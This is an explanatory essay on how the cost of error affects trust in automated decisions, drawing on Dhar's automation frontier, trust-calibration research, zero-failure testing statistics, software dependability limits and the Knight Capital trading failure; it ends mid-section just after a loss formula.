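# How the cost of error shapes trust in autonomous decision-making

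## Predictability, the cost of error, and what trust means

An autonomous decision is a choice that a machine makes and carries out without a person approving it first. Software already hides email, buys shares and steers cars this way, and all of it is sometimes wrong. The cost of error is the total loss that follows from one wrong decision, including whatever the decision sets off before someone stops it. It ranges from a message in the wrong folder to a death. Engineers, managers and lawyers have long asked how this cost should affect which decisions people give to machines, which is a separate question from how it actually does.

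Suppose a spam filter and a driverless car each decide correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000. Someone who receives a hundred messages a day will find one misfiled about every hundred days. If the car makes one safety-relevant decision a second, it will make a wrong one a little less than every three hours. The numbers are invented, but they show that equally accurate systems can carry very different risks. The car decides far more often, and its errors can cause collisions, which can't be undone the way a message can be retrieved from the junk folder.

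Hardly anyone argues about the filter, but people often argue about driverless cars, and not only on the side of caution. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* sets out two competing arguments, one of them from a neurosurgeon who called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" in the New York Times and pointed to more than 39,000 deaths on American roads in a year. The neurosurgeon's case depends on comparing the cars with human drivers, who also crash. A high cost of error is therefore not automatically a reason to keep a person at the wheel, and it is a reason to let the machine drive if the person makes more of the costly errors.

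### Dhar's map of decisions

Vasant Dhar, a New York University professor who has built machines that make investment decisions from data, proposed a way of sorting such cases in *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, published in Harvard Business Review in May 2016. He complained that people were handing over more and more decisions to machines with no framework for judging which ones to keep. His own framework came out of 25 years of work on prediction systems in finance, healthcare, education and sports.

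Dhar plots each task on a chart, with predictability on the horizontal axis, from "random" to "sure thing", and cost per error on the vertical axis. The NYU Center for Data Science, where Dhar also teaches, describes the axes as how often things go wrong and how bad it is when they do. Dhar's rule is that the higher the cost per error, the more predictable a task must be before a machine should take it over. He draws this rule as a line sloping upward from left to right, which he calls the "automation frontier". Tasks below and to the right of the line are fit for machines, while those above and to the left should stay with people. The line's slope depends on the acceptable error rate, which is the highest rate at which letting the machine decide is still better than the alternative.

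In 2016, Dhar placed long-term trading at the random end of the horizontal axis, which shows predictability. He placed driverless cars near the "sure thing" end because of the technology and physics involved, but high on the vertical axis, which shows the cost of error, because of the harm an accident can cause. He rated the cost of error as low for a program that assesses a young child's level and chooses questions to match.

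By the same reasoning, a spam filter belongs low on the chart and fairly far to the right. High-frequency trading belongs nearby if one counts a single trade, but a fault that repeats thousands of times before anyone stops it can cost far more. Predictions of who will develop diabetes are less certain, and the harm from an error depends on what follows from the prediction. A needless blood test does little harm, but a missed patient may go untreated for years. A drone that photographs crops and a drone that fires at people belong at opposite ends of the vertical axis, even if they share most of their parts.

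Dhar's placements are now out of date, and he never meant them to be permanent. New technology, more data, changes in society and looser or tighter regulation can all shift a point. Some of these changes move it sideways, as when machines get better at a task that has itself stayed the same. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) recounts how BloombergGPT, a language model trained mainly on financial text, beat the general-purpose GPT-3 on financial tasks, but GPT-4 then outperformed it on those tasks.

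Other changes move a point up or down by changing the cost of error. A liability rule that makes the manufacturer pay for every crash raises the cost of error for the manufacturer, who decides whether to sell, even if the total loss to everyone stays the same. Public values matter too, since a society that comes to regard some kind of mistake as intolerable has in effect raised the cost of that mistake. Acronym's *BTS*, a newsletter article on Dhar's later book *Thinking with Machines*, gives the example of chatbots whose makers increase their apparent empathy to attract users. The change doesn't make the chatbots less accurate, but it raises the cost of error by increasing the risk that some users slide into delusion.

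The driverless car shows a weakness in the scheme. By the time of the book, Dhar was suggesting that people might look back on 2025 as the turning point, when driverless cars began to gain more awareness of their surroundings. That is hard to reconcile with placing them near "sure thing" nine years earlier. The most likely explanation is that "predictability" covers two different things, the physics of braking, which is very regular, and the behavior of other road users, which is much less so. A machine can master the physics and still misread what a cyclist will do at a half-closed junction.

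Different errors in the same task can also have different costs. A spam filter can let junk through (a miss) or hide a genuine message (a false alarm), and the false alarm is worse. *Humble Machines* (2022) illustrates the standard statistical result that as false alarms become more harmful relative to misses, the best decision threshold shifts to allow fewer false alarms and more misses. Suppose that losing a genuine message is twenty times as bad as seeing an unwanted one, and that the two kinds of mail arrive in equal numbers. The filter should then hide a message only if its features are more than twenty times as likely in spam as in genuine mail. A filter working as designed will therefore let some spam through.

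A single task can also be split across Dhar's frontier. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a test of AI models on legal cases, considers an arrangement in which the software clears the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a lawyer. The more harm a wrongly cleared case would do, the more confident the software must be before clearing one. Designers can also lower the cost of an error. An essay in Fortune (2026) recommends AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, for work that is easy to reverse, since an error that someone catches in time does less harm.

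### Reliability, trust and reliance

Dhar treats trust as a person's willingness to turn over control to a machine. That is a natural way to talk, but it combines several things that can occur separately.

Reliability is how often the system decides correctly in a given setting, whether or not anyone knows the rate. *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), from the American research organisation MITRE, makes the same point about what it calls "real competency", which exists even if nobody can measure it accurately.

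Warranted trust is the confidence that the available evidence justifies, and it can lag behind reliability for years. MITRE gives the example of twin-engine airliners, which may fly only within a certain distance of an airport where they could divert. Airlines gain authority to fly them further out as confidence in the engine grows. The engine may have been just as reliable on its first day of service, but there was no record yet to show it.

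Felt trust is the confidence, justified or not, that users, officials or the public have in a system. Reliance is whether they let the system act, check its work, or switch it off.

The distinction between felt trust and reliance comes from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review that drew on psychology, sociology and studies of organisations. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether machine or human, will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". In their account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes whether a person intends to use it, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Often they don't, because an operator who trusts a system may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it is more trouble than it is worth.

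Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition, which most researchers used at the time, made trust an intention: the willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See place trust before intention because workload and self-confidence also affect what people intend and do, and including those influences in the definition makes it hard to tell what trust contributed. Trust therefore cannot be inferred directly from behaviour. For example, a passenger with serious misgivings may still board a driverless taxi because it is raining.

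Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds that level and leads to misuse, in which people rely on a machine where they should not. Distrust falls below it and leads to disuse, in which people turn down good help.

Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The case also shows why warranted trust needs its own term. If the system had worked well for years, that record would have justified considerable confidence the day before the fault. After the fault, the record was no longer a reason to trust the system, and the crew needed other evidence to notice the change.

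They cite paper mills as an example of distrust, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Such disuse is probably easy to undercount because there is no accident to investigate. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* quotes researchers who argue that unwillingness to adopt algorithms that outperform people "can have an enormous cost".

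Trust can also be right on average and still be of little use. Lee and See say trust has poor resolution when large differences in what machines can do produce only small differences in how much people trust them. Someone who trusts every navigation system moderately will trust the good ones too little and the bad ones too much. They call trust specific when it attaches to a particular function rather than the whole machine. A driver who has watched a car hold its lane for a thousand miles has learned a lot about its lane-keeping but very little about how it handles junctions.

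With older machines, an engineer could often inspect the mechanism as well as review past results. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Dhar attributed the trust problem of current AI largely to the way these systems represent knowledge, which is opaque to humans. A language model can also produce different outputs from the same input. If inspection reveals little, trust in a system has to depend more on its past results, and how reliable that evidence is depends on where the system is used.

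### Routine, open and contested settings

Warranted trust is easiest to build in routine settings, where similar cases recur and past results predict future ones, provided that the results come back quickly. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found that some practitioners establish trust by measuring outcomes and feeding them back into the system. This method works well when feedback is fast, but less well when mistakes are discovered long after deployment. A bank that automates small loans may process thousands of near-identical applications and still wait years to learn which approvals were wrong.

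In an open setting, such as city streets, situations arise that the test record does not contain. A long record is still useful, but it is mostly evidence about situations that have already come up, and the serious failures may occur in others. Lee and See observe that trust tends to matter less in stable, well-structured environments and more where procedures don't cover everything that happens and nobody can fully understand the automation. People therefore need trust most where evidence to justify it is hardest to get.

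In a contested setting, an opponent looks for inputs that make the system fail. An average error rate over past cases is then a much weaker guide to future failures, because the opponent picks the cases. A system that fails on one input in 10,000 can fail repeatedly if someone finds that input and keeps sending it. MITRE lists deliberate attacks alongside design defects, faulty data and unanticipated situations as things an autonomous system has to withstand, but attacks differ because the attacker learns from each attempt.

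The setting determines how well anyone can know the error rate, but how much that uncertainty matters depends on the cost of error. The settings therefore can't be ranked from safe to unsafe. Spam filtering is contested, since spammers reword their messages to get past filters, but people leave it to machines because a mistake does so little harm.

### What holds a deployment back

In April 2017, Alex Zelinsky, then Australia's Chief Defence Scientist, wrote the foreword to *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* (2018), edited by Abbass, Scholz and Reid. He looked back over a century of predictions about robots and asked "so where are all the robots?" He suggested that machines might be unable to deal with the unpredictability of open environments or, for the military, contested ones, that they might not be smart enough, or that humans might be unable to trust them. He did not choose among these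 explanations, but he thought the military might face the hardest version of the problem because its failures can have such high consequences.

The possible answers overlap. A sufficiently capable machine would cope with an open environment, so unpredictability and lack of intelligence are partly the same problem. "Cannot trust" is ambiguous, since it may mean that nobody has evidence the machine works, or that the evidence exists and people still refuse to rely on it. The list also omits law. A more workable list would include the machine's ability in the given setting, the evidence for that ability, people's willingness to rely on the machine, and law and liability.

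The binding constraint is the only condition whose easing would allow more deployment. A bakery limited by one small oven can't bake more bread by buying flour. Cases where only one condition changed help show which one binds. If use grows as soon as a better model arrives, without new rules or a persuasion campaign, the obstacle was ability. If an unchanged machine is allowed wider use after a longer record, as happened with aircraft engines, the obstacle was a lack of evidence. If a machine runs on one side of a state border but not the other, with the same record and similar customers, the law is the likely obstacle. And if operators keep switching off a legal, well-tested system that is already installed, as they may have done in the paper mills, the obstacle is their unwillingness to rely on it.

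Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* asserts that the biggest adoption problem for autonomous vehicles is that strong safety data has not led to more public trust. If low trust is the main obstacle, we would expect licensed cars to sit idle for lack of passengers. Long waits for a ride while a regulator caps the fleet would suggest that adoption is limited by the supply of cars, even if polls show low trust.

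The method has limits, partly because the conditions affect one another. For example, fear produces restrictive laws, and a law against road trials prevents the trials that might have calmed the fear. Two conditions can also be binding at once, so that easing only one achieves nothing. Sometimes the machine is worse than the baseline, and people are right to refuse it. A survey will record this as distrust, so it is easy to respond with reassurance when better engineering is required.

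A higher cost of error makes the diagnosis even harder. It raises the reliability a machine needs and the amount of evidence required to demonstrate it, and it tends to increase public anxiety and the size of lawsuits. So when a deployment with costly errors stalls, we can't conclude from the cost alone that a lack of trust stopped it.

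## How the cost of error sets the evidence needed

The cost of error determines the highest error rate at which a machine should still decide alone, and that rate determines how much testing would show the machine is below it. Both can be calculated with school algebra. As the cost of error rises, it can become impossible to show that a machine is good enough, even when it is.

### The acceptable error rate

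Suppose a shop uses software to approve refunds. The software makes a wrong decision with probability p, and each wrong decision costs L, including knock-on losses. A person who never makes mistakes could check each decision at a cost of c. Without checks, errors cost an average of pL per decision, so the shop should let the software decide when pL is less than c, or equivalently when p is less than c/L.

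Checking a decision is worthwhile when the chance of an error is greater than the cost of the check divided by the cost of the error. Meteorologists have used the same rule since the 1950s to decide when the chance of bad weather justifies paying for protection. If a check costs $2 and a wrong refund costs $20, the software can be wrong one time in ten before checking becomes worthwhile. With the same $2 check, the limit is one error in 10,000 for a bank payment where a mistake costs $20,000, and one in ten million where a mistake costs $20 million.

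Real reviewers make mistakes too. If the reviewer is wrong with probability q, a human decision costs c plus qL, and the machine should decide when p is less than q + c/L. As L rises, c/L shrinks toward zero and the limit approaches q. With a reviewer who is wrong 1% of the time, the limits in the three examples become 11%, 1.01% and very slightly over 1%. When errors are expensive enough, the cost of review hardly matters, and the machine only has to make fewer errors than the reviewer.

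This is the neurosurgeon's argument for driverless cars, written as algebra. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied the same reasoning to robotic surgery. They argued that human surgeons fail so frequently that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk.

The value of q depends on how the person works. A reviewer may have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. If she approves everything the software proposes, then q equals p, and the condition for delegating is always met because the check costs money and catches nothing. The formula also relies on averages, which suit a shop with thousands of refunds, but a company that a single error could bankrupt should set its limit lower.

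### The rule of three

The shop doesn't know p, so it has to run tests. Suppose it tries the software on n independent cases of the kind it will meet in use and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The run is convincing only if software at the limit would have been unlikely to produce it, and the usual standard for "unlikely" is 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, n is about 3/p.

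Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of operations. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without cutting a bile duct can claim, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below 1%. Engineers often use the formula in reverse to plan how long a test must run. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies the method to software that sorts cases into two classes.

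The table shows how many clean trials the three examples need.

| Cost of one error | Limit against a perfect $2 check | Clean trials needed | Limit against a $2 check that is wrong 1% of the time | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 10% | about 30 | 11% | about 27 |
| $20,000 | 0.01% | about 30,000 | 1.01% | about 297 |
| $20 million | 0.00001% | about 30 million | just over 1% | about 300 |

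The evidence needed to trust an autonomous system grows in proportion to the cost of error when the system is compared with a perfect check, but levels off near 300 trials when it is compared with a fallible person, however high that cost becomes.

That second result rarely applies in practice, because people usually add second signatures, training and checklists to bring the error rate, q, well below 1% for a $20 million decision. If q is one in a million, a machine that replaces the $2 check on such a decision needs about 2.7 million error-free trials. The often-quoted figure of 275 million failure-free miles for driverless cars comes from putting human drivers' death rate into the same formula.

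A clean run is also hard to achieve. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) considers a machine with a true error rate of 0.5% when the limit is 1%. The machine gets through the required 299 trials without an error only about 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would need an error rate of about one-sixtieth of the limit. The shop could allow one error in the test, but the number of trials required would rise from about 3 divided by the limit to about 4.7 divided by the limit, and the same machine would still pass less than a third of the time.

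One objection is that a 95% limit is too cautious for this purpose. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can backfire when used in a decision, and recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative". The shop's average loss depends on its best estimate of p, whereas the rule of three gives something close to the worst plausible value. If the shop initially treats every error rate as equally likely, its estimate after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2), so about 10,000 clean trials would be enough for the $20,000 error, instead of 30,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar problem in drug regulation, where guidance that tells companies to use the rule of three can make a side effect that never appeared in trials look more common than it is. Using the best estimate cuts the number of trials needed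 to about a third, but the number still rises in proportion to L.

Testing also costs money, because someone has to check each answer. If each check costs c, a run of 3L/c trials costs 3L, so the clean run for the $20 million error would cost about $60 million. Cheaper checks don't reduce the total, because a lower c also lowers the limit and so lengthens the test. Delegation saves at most c per decision, so the software must make at least as many decisions after the test as it made during it before the test pays for itself.

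A company can avoid most of this expense if its staff already decide every case and the software runs silently beside them. But the software is then judged against the staff's answers. If those answers are wrong 1% of the time, even perfect software has about a 95% chance of disagreeing with them at least once in 300 cases. The company needs a better standard than one reviewer's opinion, such as a second review or the eventual outcome.

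### Failure rates of one in a billion

For the most critical systems, the required failure rates are far too low for anyone to confirm by testing. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is less extravagant than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail.

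In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. Running a single copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that budgets for such equipment rarely allow more than ten. Even after that wait, one failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

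Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after seeing a system run without failure. Someone with no earlier knowledge of the system who sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, they would need to see it run for a billion hours without failure.

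Engineers can measure how fast software improves as they test and repair it, and project that trend forward, but the improvement slows as testing goes on. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed from a command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th failure and the 130th. Total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units, so a less than fourfold improvement took nearly twelve times as much testing. Testers find and remove the faults that show up often early on, which leaves the rare ones, and a repair can introduce a new fault. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one experimental program and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation standard, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

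Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails on one execution in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and far more of their errors coincided than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately can still make mistakes on the same ones. Engineers could measure how often versions fail together, but that would take as much testing as the voting system was meant to avoid. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) raises a related concern about using one AI system to check another, since both may miss the same errors.

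Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has hundreds of thousands of chances to fail on a ten-hour flight, while a system that receives one input a day has far fewer. If engineers can test each of that slower system's inputs in a tenth of a second, they can expect to complete the equivalent of the million-year test in 1.32 years. Butler and Finelli doubted that many real-time systems would qualify, because slow systems usually do more work on each input and someone still has to determine whether each answer is right.

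### Evidence from outside the test

Engineers don't rely on testing alone. They also know how a system works, can prove some of its properties mathematically, and have often built something similar before. Extremely reliable products do exist. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. If testing couldn't justify trusting such a product at the start, perhaps this other evidence could.

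Littlewood and Strigini's method can use this evidence because it combines what a person believed before the test with what the test showed. But if a company is willing to test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, it must in effect have believed in the million hours before testing. The test then adds very little, so the claim depends almost entirely on the reasons for that earlier belief.

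A good record with earlier products is one possible reason to believe that a new system is reliable enough. Suppose a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten. If nothing else is known about the method, the estimated probability that it succeeds again is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the new system falls short. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Mechanical engineers can make a bridge stronger than it needs to be and infer that it will carry a normal load. Software has no such margin, because a program may handle a million inputs correctly and fail on one that looks almost the same.

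A proof can rule out whole classes of error, which no amount of testing can do. But a proof may itself contain a mistake, and it applies only to a formal description of the product and its surroundings. A proof can show that braking software meets its specification even if the specification omits icy roads. Proof is even harder to apply to a system that learned from examples, because nobody can write down exactly what counts as, say, a pedestrian. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that several kinds of evidence together justify more confidence than any one kind, though not dramatically more.

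Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but a simulated test is only as trustworthy as the simulator and the procedure that judges the answers. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

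The retrospective also gives proof a more useful role than the 1993 paper did. Good design and proof are mainly evidence that a program has no faults. Littlewood and Strigini call the chance that it has none the "probability of perfection". Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a shutdown program is perfect, and testing suggests that if it is imperfect, it fails once in 10,000 demands. The overall chance of failure on a demand is then one in a million, a hundred times lower than testing alone could support. The weak point is the 99% figure, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

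They also rejected the common reading that their earlier work had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it, so it is very different for a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system than for a national air-traffic network.

Designers can also reduce the evidence required. Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater safety had to get it from separate protective equipment. If that equipment catches most software failures, each failure does less harm on average, so the software needs less evidence of reliability.

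### Open and contested settings

All these calculations assume that the test cases come from the same population as future cases, which is seldom true in an open setting. For example, a delivery robot that has crossed 30,000 streets in summer has no trials in snow.

Littlewood and Strigini observed that engineers could not test a program in one environment and use the results to predict its reliability in another. An operating system, for example, can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Engineers did not even have a way to describe how demanding an environment was for software.

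*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops limits on how common an unseen category could be. Even if each category is rare, their combined probability can be large when there are many of them. For example, if a thousand kinds of unusual event on city streets each occur once in 100,000 crossings, together they account for 1% of crossings. After 10,000 crossings, the robot will probably have met fewer than a hundred of the thousand kinds. If errors in these situations also cause the largest losses, a low average error rate is a poor guide to the average loss.

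Open settings also tend to break the assumption that trials are independent. If the robot makes its 30,000 crossings at the same ten junctions, they provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent crossings would. A software update causes a similar problem, because the earlier crossings tested the previous version. The company may have good reason to think the update changes little, but that is a judgment about the design rather than a test result.

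In a contested setting, past cases can mislead even if they are perfectly representative. In the bank payment example, a check costs $2, an error costs $20,000 and the limit is one error in 10,000. Suppose the software has a flaw that one natural input in a million triggers. It will pass the 30,000-trial test about 97% of the time, and passing is the right result, since the flaw costs only two cents per payment on average. But if a fraudster finds an input that triggers the flaw and sends it a hundred times, the bank loses $2 million. The software reaches its error limit if just one payment in 10,000 comes from the fraudster.

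More testing on ordinary payments would hardly have prevented this. The bank would need about three million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw once, and there could be other flaws. It could hire people to attack the software, which finds flaws much faster. But if they find nothing, the bank has learned only that these attackers failed in the time they had. It can't use that to estimate an error rate for the next attacker, who may have more time or a better idea.

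### The price of checking

So far c, the cost of a check, has been fixed at $2, but it varies with the task. Catalini and colleagues treat this cost as the central problem of an economy with capable AI agents. In their model, the cost of verifying a result is the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the result is correct, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer learns in milliseconds that code doesn't compile, whereas an investor may wait years to learn that a company was a bad choice. Experience helps people judge sooner but also raises their wages, so hiring a more experienced expert doesn't always make checking cheaper.

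The model separates work that people can afford to check from work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues call the second kind the "Runaway Risk Zone", because companies may find it profitable to let machines act there without any check. This is because, in the model's formula, the acceptable error rate rises with the cost of checking. If checking a $20,000 decision costs $200 instead of $2, the limit rises from one error in 10,000 to one in 100, even though the machine is no more accurate and its errors do as much harm as before.

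A limit of one error in 100 is reasonable only if the decision has to be made. If the decision is worth $50 to the company, the machine should act unchecked only when its errors cost less than $50 per decision on average, which means fewer than one error in 400 decisions. With more errors than this, it is better not to make the decision. A company may also bear only part of the loss. If customers bear $19,000 of each $20,000 error, the company loses only $1,000, so it can save money by skipping the $200 check even when the machine is wrong almost one time in five.

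Catalini and colleagues conclude that the binding constraint on growth is becoming "the scarcity of trust" rather than a shortage of intelligence. Their argument is theoretical, and much of the conclusion follows from how they set up the model. In the model, automation gets cheaper as computing power and knowledge grow, while verification depends on limited human time and experience. They explain how verification could become the bottleneck, but they don't measure either cost across real tasks to establish whether it has.

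*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models a single organisation where reviewers are scarce. Software gives each incoming task a risk score, and the organisation either accepts the machine's decision or queues the task for human review. Adding a task to a long queue delays everything behind it, so the cost of a check, which replaces c in the rule, is the reviewer's fee plus the cost of that extra delay. The organisation should therefore let the machine decide riskier cases when the queue is long than when it is short.

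The software's reliability drifts, so the same risk score can come to mean a higher chance of error, perhaps because the mix of cases has changed. Wang and Rachev show that the organisation should then send more cases to people if the extra risk outweighs the expected congestion. But reviewers are also most likely to be overloaded at that point.

Wang and Rachev simulated a content-moderation service that received ten items a minute. It had five reviewers who could each handle 1.2 items a minute, so the team could handle six, although the paper gives the total as 7.5. A policy with one fixed threshold had an average cost of 58.37 and a severe error rate of 40.85%. When the threshold responded to the length of the queue, the cost fell to 27.00 and the severe error rate to 4.65%. When it also responded to drift, the cost fell only slightly, to 26.05, but the severe error rate fell to 2.54%.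 These figures depend on invented costs and drift rates, so they are better evidence of how the policies compare than of how any real service would perform.

In the model, no choice of threshold can prevent a growing backlog if safety requires more reviews than people can complete. Suppose the service must review half its items in normal times and 90% during drift to remain safe. If drift occupies a fifth of the time, people must review an average of 5.8 items a minute, so a team that can handle six can just keep up. If drift occupies a third of the time, the average rises to 6.3, and the queue will grow indefinitely unless the service relaxes its safety standard, hires reviewers or turns work away.

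Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers never make mistakes or tire, so a real team would probably reach its limit sooner. They mention adversarial activity as a possible cause of drift, but in their model drift comes and goes at random. An opponent could wait until the queue was long, or fill it with harmless but suspicious-looking items, then attack while the organisation was letting the machine decide more cases.

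### When evidence is the binding constraint

The acceptable error rate and the rule of three together show whether insufficient ability or insufficient evidence is holding back a deployment. If the machine's true error rate is above q + c/L, the machine isn't good enough, and more testing will only confirm that. If the true rate is below q + c/L but nobody can collect about 3/(q + c/L) relevant, error-free trials, or equally strong evidence of another kind, the obstacle is a lack of evidence. A better machine would not help much then, since even a perfect one would need the same number of trials.

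Nobody can observe a machine's true error rate directly. If 30,000 error-free trials are needed, a company whose machine is reliable enough and one whose machine is slightly too unreliable may both have completed 10,000 without an error. A developer's claim that its product is ready and only the paperwork is missing therefore deserves some caution, even when the developer believes it.

A lack of evidence is most likely to keep a machine out of use when errors do serious harm, people already make very few of them, and useful trials accumulate slowly. Aircraft software is a good example. Evidence is less likely to be the obstacle when people make many errors and cases are plentiful. If doctors miss 10% of cases of some disease, a machine needs to detect it in only about 30 affected patients in a row to show that it misses fewer. If such a machine still isn't in use after thousands of successful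 trials, the reason is probably people's reluctance to use it, the law, or a harm or expense that the calculation left out.

An organisation that lacks evidence can sometimes collect it by starting with smaller stakes. If a bank caps automatic payments at $200 instead of $20,000, it needs 300 error-free trials to justify dropping a $2 check that catches every error. It can then raise the cap as the record grows, much as airlines did with the range of twin-engine aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini considered setting less stringent requirements early in a system's working life, but thought people should openly treat this as a political choice about acceptable risk. Starting with smaller stakes also works only if small cases resemble large ones, and they may not, since a fraudster who ignores a $200 payment may work hard to steal $20,000.

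## Knight Capital: routine decisions that became costly

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes while filling 212 small customer orders. The loss occurred in a field that seems well suited to automated decisions, because similar orders recur all day, results come back within moments, and a single bad order usually costs little. For these reasons, Dhar's scheme lists high-frequency trading among the tasks with a low cost of error.

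The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the morning's events in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

### How the fault spread

The failure began in a router, a program that took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until the customer's order was filled. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had done similar work and used a counter to stop once an order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. If Power Peg ran again, it would keep sending orders no matter how many shares it had traded.

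In July 2012, Knight was preparing for the 1 August opening of a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, technicians copied the new code onto the router's eight servers in stages, but one technician missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, so nobody noticed that this server would start Power Peg when a flagged order arrived.

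The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth sent orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The account mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. Knight's engineers searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed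 the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the router, the router had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving 397 million shares. Knight held about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of stock it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors got worse prices as a result, while others got better prices and so gained part of the money Knight lost.

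### The fault as the unit of cost

A single fault caused all of Knight's bad trades, which together lost $460 million. The average loss was about $115 on each trade of roughly 100 shares, so a manager who looked only at the cost of one bad trade would have had little reason to worry.

Suppose a router sends four million orders a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, and each bad order loses $115. If the errors are independent, the firm should expect about four a day, at a cost of $460, and will lose more than $2,000 only about once in four million days. Now suppose the errors instead come from a single fault that has a one-in-a-million chance each day of spoiling every order. The average loss is still $460 a day, but the firm would lose $460 million on the day the fault occurred. A firm that considers only averages would accept the same error rate in both cases, even though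 only the second could bankrupt it in a day.

Repetition also provides less evidence than it seems to. Knight's router had handled huge numbers of orders since 2003, but none of them had tested whether Power Peg still worked. The relevant trials were installations of new code, which a firm carries out far less often than it trades. By the rule of three, 100 installations without a serious fault would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of a serious fault per installation is below about 3%. The customers' orders on 1 August were ordinary, but the earlier record was a poor guide because the software had changed.

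Routine decisions are therefore low-risk only if their errors are independent or someone can stop a repeated error early. The SEC order describes how speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". A clerk could also misread an instruction the same way every time, but would trade far more slowly than Knight's router, which made nearly 1,500 trades a second.

### From a failure to a loss

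Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a formula that separates the fault from its spread:

Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

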